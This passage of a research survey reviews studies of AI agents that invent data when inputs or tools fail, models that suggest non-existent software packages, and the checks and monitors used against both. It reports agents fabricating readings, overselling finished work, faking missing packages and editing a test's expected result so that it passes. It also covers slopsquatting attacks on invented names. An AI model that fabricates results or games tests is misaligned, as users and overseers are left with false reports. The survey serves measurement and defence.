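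Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases. The report of invented people comes from Lemkin. The deletion attracted more attention, but Lemkin could see that the data was gone and could restore it. Fake records can be harder to deal with because they make a program seem to work.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on three research tasks with empty or badly incomplete data, so that the only honest response was to stop and explain why. Given a file with nine column headings and no rows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, made up vibration and temperature readings for four machines that did not exist, and wrote a maintenance schedule for them.

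Each model attempted each task three times with a prompt that forbade it to stop, ask questions or report failure, and three times without it:

| Outcome | With the pressure prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

The prompt had almost no effect on whether the models invented data, but it had a large effect on whether they disclosed it. Yang and colleagues also write that every model generated synthetic data in all the missing-data scenarios, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Disclosure helps a person who reads the report, but a program that reads only the data file will still process the numbers as real data.

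Agents also invent results even when explicitly told not to. For *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to reproduce the results of 30 physics papers and told them not to write the outputs directly into the code. When simulations crashed or ran too slowly, agents on several tasks wrote the outputs in anyway, or drew a plausible curve and saved its points as results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from their instructions over a long task, but do not report how often agents invented results.

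Ordinary use is less extreme than these tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge thousands of real coding sessions and found that agents had seriously oversold their work in 1.8% of those from a public collection. In one session, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned only empty replies. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved the answers in a file that other agents were supposed to treat as final. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety incidents in public bug reports about coding tools and rated 326 of them high or critical. Agents in these reports often suppressed errors or claimed to have finished without evidence, but people mostly report incidents that went badly, so the figures can't show how common such behaviour is.

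Fake data does more lasting damage when an agent writes it into a program, because the program can produce it again on every run. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that when downloads failed, earth-science agents filled variables with random numbers and named the variables as if they held climate or weather model output. The developers now ban all synthetic substitutes, and a code checker stops any program that contains this pattern. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026), early versions of the software recorded failed downloads as negative findings about the projects being assessed. The software showed no error, and a failed run could overwrite the last good dataset.

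*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for failures that reach the user as convincing text. The study followed a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. Despite 4,286 automated tests, silent failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

### What newer models do better

The best models now rarely produce plain nonsense, as Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025, although the loops in Aider show that some combinations of model and harness still do. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) compared models from the same families and found that weaker ones tended to repeat themselves when uncertain, while more advanced ones tended to invent facts. This is a drawback of the improvement, because invented facts are much harder to spot than repeated text.

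Some newer models are also better at stopping when they lack a value. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) deleted facts that coding agents needed for a task and counted how often each agent said it was blocked:

| Model and harness | Said it was blocked | Recreated the missing file | Carried on in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 | 0 | 2 |
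| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 |

The samples are small, but the gap between Opus and Haiku is too wide to be chance, and both ran in the same harness. The comparison with GPT-5 is less clear because it ran in a different harness. The study counted a fabrication only if the agent recreated the missing file, so an agent that put a guessed value somewhere else would appear in the last column.

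A clearer placeholder did not noticeably help Haiku, the weakest Claude model. In a further 96 trials, half of the placeholders included a note that someone had withheld the value for a trial. Haiku said it was blocked in 8 of one set of 48 trials and 5 of the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

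## Invented package names in the software supply chain

Most software relies on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. A package registry stores them under unique names, and an installer fetches them. The main registries are PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript, and anyone can publish on either. When a programmer types `pip install` and a name, the installer does three things:

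1. It looks up that exact name in the registry.
2. It downloads the package, along with any others that this one needs.
3. It places the code on the computer and may run part of it immediately.

The installer stops with an error if the registry has no package with that name. Otherwise, it installs the package, even if it is not the one the programmer needed.

When a language model lacks the right package name, it tends to generate a plausible one. Trying to install a package that doesn't exist produces an error and wastes a few minutes. But if somebody has published a package under the invented name, the installation succeeds and may run a stranger's code, with no error to signal the mistake. Security researchers call it "slopsquatting" when an attacker registers such a name on purpose.

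An invented package name in a program's code becomes dangerous when a person or an agent runs an install command or adds the name to the manifest, the file that declares a project's packages. The name in the code does not download anything by itself. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) point out in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* that a Rust program fails to build if its code uses a package missing from the manifest.

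### The first large measurement

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of the problem, *We Have a Package for You!*, which won an award at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python, and 14 of those models also got tasks in JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total. Some tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages.

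To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers searched it for install commands. They also asked the model twice, once showing it the code and once the task. They then compared the names with lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024:

| Models | Share of package names that did not exist |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 19.7% (440,445 of 2.23 million) |
| Three commercial models | 5.2% |
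| 13 open models | 21.7% |
| Best commercial model (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.59% |
| Best open model (DeepSeek 1B) | 13.63% |

Most of the models tested were open, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the overall figure is close to the average for open models. Two versions of CodeLlama performed worst. The security company Socket reports that they invented package names in over a third of their outputs.

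The 440,445 invented package names included 205,474 different ones. To see whether the same names recurred, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the name appeared in all ten answers, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker who registers a recurring name could catch many people, because later users would receive the same name. Repetition also helps defenders, because registry operators can block names they know models will suggest.

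In 2024, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so a check for typing errors would have missed most of them. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages, which the models had suggested for the wrong language.

### Rates on models from 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November:

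| Model | Invented share of all package names | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The open model DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of invented packages similar to those of the commercial models, so the large gap between the two groups in 2024 has closed at this level. The lowest rate has hardly changed since GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by another because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the tasks, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

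The comparison with 2024 is not exact. Churilov counted names in install commands and import statements and did not ask the models for lists of packages. The old tasks have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates. More models have come out since April, and an agent that can search the registry before it answers may have a lower rate than any of these.

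Invented package names are hard to count accurately because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import statements as inventions and reported rates of 4.62–6.10%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error with modules that come with the language and so appear in no registry. Counting them as inventions raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points in the paper's tests.

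Small models still invent far more package names than larger ones. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models small enough to run on a single graphics chip and found overall rates of invented names from 16.1% to 47.9% across four programming languages. In Rust, however, Zheng and colleagues found similar rates across 14 models of very different sizes, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus.

Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented. More than half differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suspects that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and that every company trains its models on the same tutorials. If so, one company cannot remove the risk by improving its own model, because users of other companies' models would still receive the invented names.

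### How often someone registers an invented name

Of the 2,282 names the models invented in April, 25 (about 1%) were in the registries by November. At least one was published with malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using the names.

An early version of the study's list of names that all five models invent was public by mistake for about six months. In that time, one of the 104 names on the final list was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, so publication had no visible effect. But the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a jump from about 1% to 10%.

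Old malware may be the larger concern. At least 23 package names that the models suggested had hosted malicious code before the registries removed it. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with its own harmless placeholders.

### How react-codeshift spread

On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name react-codeshift on npm. No package of that name had ever existed, but in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen counted 237 GitHub repositories that told AI agents to run it. A search result in the same post lists 215 matching files, so the exact number depends on how and when they were counted.

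A model had apparently created the name react-codeshift by merging the names of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools that help programmers update old code. Eriksen traced the name to a single change on 17 October 2025, in which a developer added 47 model-written "skills" to a public repository. Skills are text files containing instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. At least two of them contained commands beginning `npx react-codeshift`. The program npx runs a JavaScript tool, first downloading it from npm if it is not already on the computer.

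Nobody appears to have tested the commands. Somebody translated the file into Japanese and kept the invented name. About 100 of the 237 repositories were forks, complete copies that a user can make with one click, and one user had put the file in more than 30 repositories. The count therefore exaggerates how many people chose to rely on the file, since the owner of a fork may never have opened it.

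Before npx downloads a tool, it asks for permission, but Eriksen writes that agents and people alike just approve the request. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, mostly by mirrors and security scanners, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 times over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, because downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero. That is plausible, but the download counts don't show whether an agent or a curious programmer downloaded the package. Nobody was harmed, because the package was empty.

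By 7 March the original skill used jscodeshift and another tool, codemod, according to a security scan on skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026). Forks do not update automatically, so copies of the old command probably remain. The scan also flagged the corrected commands because they download code from other people's websites, a risk that remains even when the package name is valid.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found 120 web domains with files that were written to guide AI agents and referred to unclaimed names.

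### Checks before installation

The usual checks differ most in what they do once somebody has registered the invented name:

| Check | What it catches | After someone registers the name |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | Unexpected changes to packages already in use | Does not stop the first installation |
| Allow-list | Any package that nobody has approved | Still blocks it |
| Registry lookup | Names that do not exist | Lets it through |
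| Minimum age | Packages or versions published very recently | Blocks it until the waiting period ends |
| Human review | Unknown publishers and packages with no history | Works if the reviewer checks more than the name |

A **lock file** records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of each package's contents, so that everyone installs the same code. If an invented package gets into the file, the installer will install it on every machine. A lock file would probably not have covered react-codeshift, because the skills ran it as a separate tool and did not add it to the project.

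An **allow-list** is the strongest of these checks against an invented name that someone has registered, because it does not depend on what strangers publish. However, somebody has to approve every new package. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and reactive because they need constant updating. A good list also specifies where each package may come from. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents are much better at rejecting suspicious names than suspicious sources, and recommends that the harness check installations.

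The most common advice is to look up the package name in the registry, but this is the weakest check. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of model inventions, and found all four on PyPI on 2 September 2026. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. A programmer who installed `tabula` would get the wrong tool, even though nobody had registered the name as an attack. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. A lookup can also wrongly reject a company's private package because it isn't on the public registry.

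A **minimum age**, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore anything published in, say, the past week. This gives scanners and researchers time to find malware. It does not stop an attacker who registers a name and waits, because models may suggest the same name for months. It would also have let through the 2012 `tabula`. The main drawback is that it also delays urgent security fixes. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) recommends exempting only the exact version someone has reviewed, so that the package's other releases still have to wait.

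The same study found a configuration error that can disable a second safeguard. The installer pnpm can compare the evidence of who published a release with the evidence for earlier releases, and users can set it to skip this check for releases over a certain age. In 157 of the GitHub repositories sampled, that age was equal to or shorter than the cooldown, so any release old enough to install was also old enough to skip the check. Even with the right settings, the check can't help with the first release of an invented package, because there is no earlier release to compare.

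**Human review** can catch what the other checks miss. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, retells an incident at Softjourn, a software firm that requires a manual check of every package an AI suggests. An agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered, but the engineer saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped. This is a second-hand account of one success. Human review can also fail, because an attacker can make a package page look respectable and, as the 47 skills show, a large batch of generated files easily gets past people.

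Registries can also protect all their users by refusing to register a name. When Churilov privately reported the original list, PyPI's security team replied that its rules already blocked all but 41 of more than 100 Python names. Refusing names works only for those that somebody has found and reported.

### Helping models choose real packages

Spracklen and colleagues also tried to make models invent fewer package names. The clearest success was further training on answers that contained only real packages, which cut one DeepSeek model's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%. However, this training may do more harm than good, because the share of programming problems the model solved on a standard test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

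Giving a model a few relevant package names from the registry takes fewer resources. In Djire and colleagues' tests, this lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%, but for JavaScript it raised the rate in seven of eight models, perhaps because the names were poorly chosen. Zheng and colleagues found that the method did not effectively reduce inventions in Rust, where Djire and colleagues had seen a large improvement. The results may differ because Djire and colleagues tested requests for package lists, while Zheng and colleagues studied complete code.

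A low rate of invented names can also be misleading, because a model can avoid inventions by recommending nothing. Djire and colleagues therefore scored relevance separately and gave an empty answer zero. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes them, to eliminate non-existent ones. But any method that treats the registry as the list of valid names will accept an invented name once somebody has registered it.

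### When an agent replaces a missing package

Even a clear error from the installer may not reach the user. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to get projects running, but each project needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a private server. Most agents wrote a substitute with the missing package's name, the project's tests passed, and the harness usually recorded a success.

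In one test, a secret key was missing. The agent invented one, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected result in the project's test to match.

With one harness, SetupX, the agent faked the package in all 16 runs that had no rule against it. When Matter added an explicit rule to the prompt, the agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. Putting the rule in the project's documentation was even less effective, with the package faked in 21 of 24 runs, partly because many agents never opened the file.

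Matter then built a simpler harness with a direct rule against faking packages and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models tested faked a package in any of the 16 runs. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that agents need an acceptable way to fail as well as a prohibition. Applying the remedy to another harness, Repo2Run, also required a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing the tests.

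## What AI agents do when a tool returns nothing usable

An agent that asks a bank's database for a balance may get an error message, a blank or a string of garbled characters. It can then tell the user the balance is unavailable or state a balance anyway. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* examined this choice with 1,024 questions about fictional company records in 16 areas, including bank accounts, flights and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply. The harness made the model call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply, so retrying did not help.

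### Reported errors and silent failures

Suppose a user asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the tool returns the status "ok" with `#Zx!!` where the balance should be. The study sorts the possible answers into four groups:

- **Honest report:** the agent gives no balance and explains that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- **Unfaithful refusal:** the agent gives no balance but says it cannot access account balances. This is false, because the tool exists for that purpose.
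- **Hedged answer:** the agent says the balance appears to be `#Zx!!` but may be corrupted.
- **Fabrication:** the agent states a balance without a warning. It may invent one, such as $4,182.30, or repeat `#Zx!!` as if it were the balance.

The study counts unfaithful refusals and fabrications as dishonest. Its main results cover 688 of the questions and exclude the other 336, which asked for something outside the tool's described purpose. An agent that said it had no access in those cases could have been telling the truth.

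The table shows the share of dishonest answers for each of the eight failure types under two prompts. One prompt contained no instruction about tool replies, and the other told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Each percentage comes from 86 questions.

| What the tool returned | Status | No instruction | Told to use the tool's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
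| Timeout | Error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | OK | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | OK | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Reply without the necessary field | OK | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | OK | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | OK | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| All types | | 10.17% | 14.10% |

Signalled failures led to almost no dishonest answers. With the second prompt, there were none in 172 responses, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The rate varied widely among silent failures and was highest when the tool's reply contained some text in place of the answer.

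Those highest rates are less alarming than they look, because the published rates combine placeholders with invented amounts. An agent that writes "The balance is [REDACTED]" has fabricated an answer by the study's definition, but a person would see that the balance is missing. The difference between a placeholder and an invented amount matters less if the answer goes to a program that stores whatever it receives.

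All these figures come from one older model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The instruction to use the tool's value raised fabrication in all three, by 17.5, 6.2 and 15.3 percentage points respectively. Another Gemini model assigned the labels, and one person checked only 30 of them, so small differences between the rates are weak evidence.

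### When a search tool reports that it found nothing

A search tool often can't signal a failure because it hasn't detected one. It returns the closest passages it has, even if none of them answers the question. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do if the tool reports that it found nothing. They removed the passages containing the answers to 557 general-knowledge questions from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The tool then returned either its usual results or a short message that it had found nothing reliable.

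The table gives the share of questions on which each agent abstained, averaged over two sets of questions:

| Agent | Usual search results | Message that nothing was found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the test, answered from memory. After an error message, they were right on 39% of the questions and gave wrong or hedged answers on about 43%. A correct answer from memory can be useful to someone asking about history, but no model can recall the balance of a fictional account. The results are therefore consistent with the near-zero rates for reported errors in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They show that an error message is not enough to make a model abstain when it can answer from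 memory. An instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, worked better for these two models, raising abstention to about 17%.

Search-R1 is a small model trained to search, with rewards only for correct answers. In 72% of the cases where it answered wrongly after the message, the model described a finding in its reasoning that it had never seen. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that a model learns to guess if "I don't know" never earns a point.

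The wording of the message had a large effect on Haiku 4.5. On the simpler set of questions, it abstained at these rates:

| What the tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Usual passages | 15.6% |
| Usual passages with a warning of low confidence | 17.5% |
| The code NULL_RESULT | 25.3% |
| An empty list | 25.3% |
| The code with an explanation | 34.2% |
| The same, with advice to rephrase the search or answer "unknown" | 69.6% |

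A sentinel value worked no better than an empty list. The warning hardly helped, because the agent still had passages to draw on.

In these tests the tool always sent the message in the right cases, because the researchers had removed the answers themselves. Real detectors were much less accurate. One that used only the search engine's relevance scores caught 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that judged the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

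### The status line

Developers usually build agents with a framework, which supplies a ready-made harness and system prompt. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* checked the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a failed tool. With the same Gemini model, dishonest answers made up 24.67% of responses under CrewAI's prompt, 13.41% under LlamaIndex's and 12.06% under the smolagents prompt. CrewAI's prompt had the strongest wording requiring a final answer. The ranking is rough because the researchers tested smolagents in live conversations and the other two with replayed ones.

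They then tried several additions to their own prompt. The most effective required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a separate line before its answer. It told the model to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value, and listed examples such as an empty result or unreadable text.

| Prompt | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Use the tool's value | 14.10% |
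| The same, with an instruction to check the reply | 6.54% |
| Instruction to check the reply instead | 4.51% |
| Use the tool's value, with the status line | 0.87% |

The status line improved the answers to 92 questions and made one worse. The researchers say it helps because it gives the model something acceptable to write in place of an answer. Matter's simpler harness for installing software had a similar effect when it gave agents a clear way to stop and report a missing package.

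The line also helped with the frameworks' own prompts, though less. It reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents. With CrewAI, it reduced the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the subject areas that the researchers set aside for the final test.

Other programs can read the status line too. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its answer was honest in over 99.6% of cases. When it left the line out, it fabricated an answer in 46–49% of cases, so a harness could reject any answer that has no status line.

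Every tool reply in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. A developer would also need to test the status line on good replies to see how often the model rejects them. The other three models were tested only with an instruction to check the reply, which reduced fabrication in all of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the status line works on those models.

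### Partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents had to complete 30 tasks with several steps, using real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers disrupted one tool call in each run in one of nine ways, such as locking a database, denying access to a file or returning only part of the data. Every task had another route to the right answer. Four agents each made 525 such runs:

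| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Haiku 4.5 found the right answer about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. Scoring only correct answers would have hidden most of the difference between them.

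In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned half the rows of a table, with no warning that any were missing. The agent reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750. Any wrong or unsupported final answer counts as a fabrication in the study. Under a stricter definition this answer would not qualify, because the agent correctly added up real data and its false claim was that the rows were complete.

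Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault, while a locked database led to it in 6.1%. When the system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and only 6.6% in a correct answer. When the researchers repeated the file tests and let agents change the permissions, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. A real company would not always want agents to do this, because someone may have restricted the file on purpose.

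The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the reply already had only one row.

To isolate the effect of a reply's content, the researchers changed only what the tool returned at a given point. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. The 16.0% rate is much higher than the near-zero rate for reported errors in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. One likely reason is that these agents could look for the answer elsewhere, and those that found another source but made a mistake with it also counted as fabricating.

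The researchers call the main problem "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it arrives. After a partial or malformed reply, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. When agents did not reason in writing before each action, the overall fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

Instructing agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. When tools returned partial data, however, the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it, probably because the agents did not notice that anything was missing.

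### What a monitoring model changed

The same study added a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agents. Once an error had appeared, it reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent submitted its final answer, the monitor ran several checks:

1. If the answer contained no figure that a program could check, the agent had to restate its result.
2. For a sum, average or count, a program recalculated the result from the rows the agent had retrieved.
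3. For other figures, a program looked for the answer's main values in the tools' replies.
4. If the answer passed, the model checked that it addressed the original question.

An objection was a soft block, because the agent could revise its answer and resubmit it. The researchers had first tried asking a model whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones, so the researchers gave most of the checking to ordinary code.

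| Supervision | Fabricated | Fabricated after partial data | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 17.3% | 38.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Code-only version | 13.4% | 40.7% | 31.9% | 54.7% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 56.3% |

The monitor helped least with partial data. The $32,000 total would pass the recalculation because the program would add up the same incomplete rows. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted because no error had triggered it.

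It also made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. The two Llama models gained the most from this. Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

### Why an empty result is ambiguous

An agent can misread a reply even when the tool is working as its makers intended. *SilentProbe* sent four searches to a commercial directory of people and their jobs. The service uses the code `vp` for vice presidents and writes a range of 51 to 200 employees as `51,200`. All four replies had the status 200 and no error message:

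| Job level | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

Spelling out "vice president" reduced the number of matches from 28,417 to zero. Nothing in the reply showed that the term was the problem, which was also true when the job-search service received the word "internship".

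Replacing the comma with a hyphen had a less obvious effect, making the service ignore the company size and return every vice president, as it did when the size was missing. About 82% of those people worked at companies of the wrong size. A check that a narrower search returns no more rows than a broader one would not catch this error, because the two counts are equal.

Whether a service reported a mistake in a request depended largely on how its documentation stated the permitted values. Researchers sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 companies and excluded those that the service interpreted correctly. Of the remaining requests, all 111 produced an error when the permitted values were in a form that software could check, while 44 of 61 failed silently when the values were only in a written description. In a public collection of 2,501 API documents, only 15.2% of the 721,320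 parameters had any rule that software could check.

Monid, an intermediary that passes requests to the companies' services, caught 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached those services. The result therefore shows the value of a validator with a list to check against, but gives little evidence of how the services themselves would have responded. The researchers disclose their affiliation with Monid.

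Twelve models then received ordinary search tasks. One field asked for a person's department. The service accepted 18 terms, but the field's description gave only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models used a term that the service did not recognise. When the field's definition listed all 18 terms, none of 89 attempts failed.

In 94 conversations, the agent ended up with no rows after a search that should have found many people. The agents responded as follows:

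- 12% tried a different term, but none of them found the right one.
- 41% told the user that no such people existed, and most of those did so without any reservation.
- 12% gave an invented figure.

One agent answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another estimated 5 to 7 million engineers, a figure the tool had not supplied. Agents looking for security staff tried "information security", "security" and "infosec", but the service filed these people under "it". Trying more synonyms would have helped little, since "it" is not a synonym for any of those terms.

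The researchers recommend repeating an empty search without the filter. This shows whether the database has any records, but not whether the filter is faulty, because a correct filter with no matches would also return zero rows and removing it would return many. An agent can also mistake the unfiltered result for the answer. One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 rows, which would have been the wrong answer to a question about engineers.

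Another service's documentation listed the possible conditions of a car as "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. The service applied that filter and returned a believable list of the wrong cars. Only someone who knew the original request could have noticed the error.

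### Where scientific tools lose information

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* looked for similar gaps in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. An agent's request first goes to a wrapper, a small program that translates it for the database's API. The reply comes back the same way, and information can disappear at any stage. The audit distinguishes seven locations:

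| Location of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The database itself | ChIP-Atlas records a chemically modified form of a protein under the name of the ordinary protein |
| A feature missing from the API | ChIP-Atlas offers one type of analysis only on its website |
| Part of a feature missing from the API | Expression Atlas returns gene activity without the unit of measurement |
| A feature missing from the wrapper | Agents cannot request the overall totals of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial molecules |
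| Part of a feature missing from the wrapper | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, leaves out scores for the quality of a genome |
| A reply the agent cannot use | No confirmed cases |
| A reply the agent misreads | An agent took a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 for a simple count |

That last score is -10 × log₁₀(q), where a smaller q means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 500 therefore corresponds to q = 10⁻⁵⁰, which is extremely strong evidence.

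People confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases covering 15 databases. The failure rate was 75% for Expression Atlas and 67% for both AMPSphere and BV-BRC. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in an API and 25 in a wrapper. A better model would not have recovered the missing information in those 77 cases. At most, it could have noticed the gap and warned the user.

These percentages do not show how often such tools fail in normal use, and the researchers warn against treating them as representative. They built their tests around likely problems that an AI system had found by searching the documentation.

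When a clinical trial has not posted its results, the ClinicalTrials.gov website shows this, but the wrapper returns an empty list of outcomes with a success status, so an agent might conclude that the trial measured nothing. A search of EMDB, a database of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 rows from more than 61,000 entries. The researchers noticed that the agent usually told the user about explicit errors, such as a failed authorisation, but often did not mention that a list might be incomplete.

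### Wrong replies that agents question and then repeat

A false value in a tool's reply can mislead an agent even when the agent could have worked out the right value itself. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026, first titled *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*) tested 14 models with three tools. The researchers edited web search results to support a wrong answer, inserted false claims into summaries from a second AI model, and altered a program that runs code for the agent so that it multiplied every number it printed by a fixed factor.

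The study's adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent gives the false value as its answer. Its override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model usually gets right without the tool.

The average adoption rate was above one third for every tool and reached 68.0% for web search. With plausible false values, the override rates were 56.4% for search, 26.8% for the second model's summaries and 33.5% for code. The rates for search are the least surprising, because the researchers had removed the correct answer from the search results, and a person relying on the same pages might well have believed the false one. Arithmetic is a fairer test of judgement because the agent can check it.

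Implausible answers were less persuasive. When the researchers replaced the right answer with the answer to an unrelated question, the override rate for search fell to 6.6%. Invented names and absurd figures, such as the year 54543, still overrode 26.8% of correct answers.

Some models noticed the problem and repeated the false value anyway. Two Qwen models show their full reasoning, so the researchers could see what they had written before adopting a wrong result from the code tool:

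| Model | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the right value | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

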